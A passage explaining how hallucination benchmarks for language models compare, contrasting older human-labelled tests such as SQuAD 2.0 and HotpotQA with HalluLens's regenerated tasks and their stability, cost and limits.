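The questions don't change, so researchers can compare a model from 2026 with one from 2020 if they use the same prompt and labelling rule and neither model has memorised the answers. A newer test like HalluHard doesn't have results going back that far.

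The older tests can also isolate one kind of failure, and someone trying to fix a model needs to know which kind occurred. If a model answers a SQuAD 2.0 question that is correctly labeled unanswerable, it has given an answer the paragraph doesn't support. A failed claim in HalluHard could result from a bad search, an unreadable PDF, a misread source or incorrect recall.

People wrote SQuAD 2.0's questions and HotpotQA's answers, and checked every claim in Min and colleagues' original biographies. Other researchers, such as Lage and Ostermann, still use those human-checked claims to test new fact-checking software. In HalluHard, models wrote many of the questions and assigned the labels, and people checked only samples of the labels.

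### HalluLens and regenerated questions

Bang and colleagues designed HalluLens to keep the convenience of a standard test while preventing models from memorising it. It has three new tasks, and a program can generate new questions for them at each evaluation.

PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 short closed-book questions. To build it, a program sorts Wikipedia articles into ten difficulty levels by how central they are in Wikipedia's network of links, and picks 500 from each level. A language model writes a question about one section of each article and answers it from the text. In a sample, 97.2% of these reference answers were correct.

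LongWiki has 250 prompts that need answers of at least a paragraph, such as one about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. Software splits the answers into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. For the third task, NonExistentRefusal, the program invents animals, medicines, products and businesses, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. A model passes if it doesn't treat them as real.

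Changing the questions had little effect on the PreciseWikiQA results. Over three runs, the scores had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point or less, and the models' ranking stayed the same. The scores are stable enough to separate most models, but not close pairs such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B, which answered 18.5% and 18.4% of the questions correctly.

HalluLens generates new questions, which largely prevents models from succeeding by memorizing answers. However, its results depend on other models. If researchers replace the model that writes the questions, the difficulty may change, so they would need to keep the old one to compare scores over several years. LongWiki also uses a 405-billion-parameter model to extract and check claims, which makes it much slower and more expensive than comparing short answers.

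Regeneration doesn't make the tasks more like ordinary use. The two tasks about real subjects rely on Wikipedia, and none of the three involves follow-up questions or citations. LongWiki leaves out the more obscure half of the articles because models would decline too many prompts about them. HalluLens defines a hallucination as a conflict with the training data, but Fan and colleagues object that a long answer may include something the model learned from another website, which a Wikipedia check would wrongly count as a hallucination.

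The same model's results also differ considerably across the three tasks. GPT-4o had the best precision on LongWiki, at 71%, but it accepted 42% of the invented subjects as real, which placed it tenth of the 13 models.
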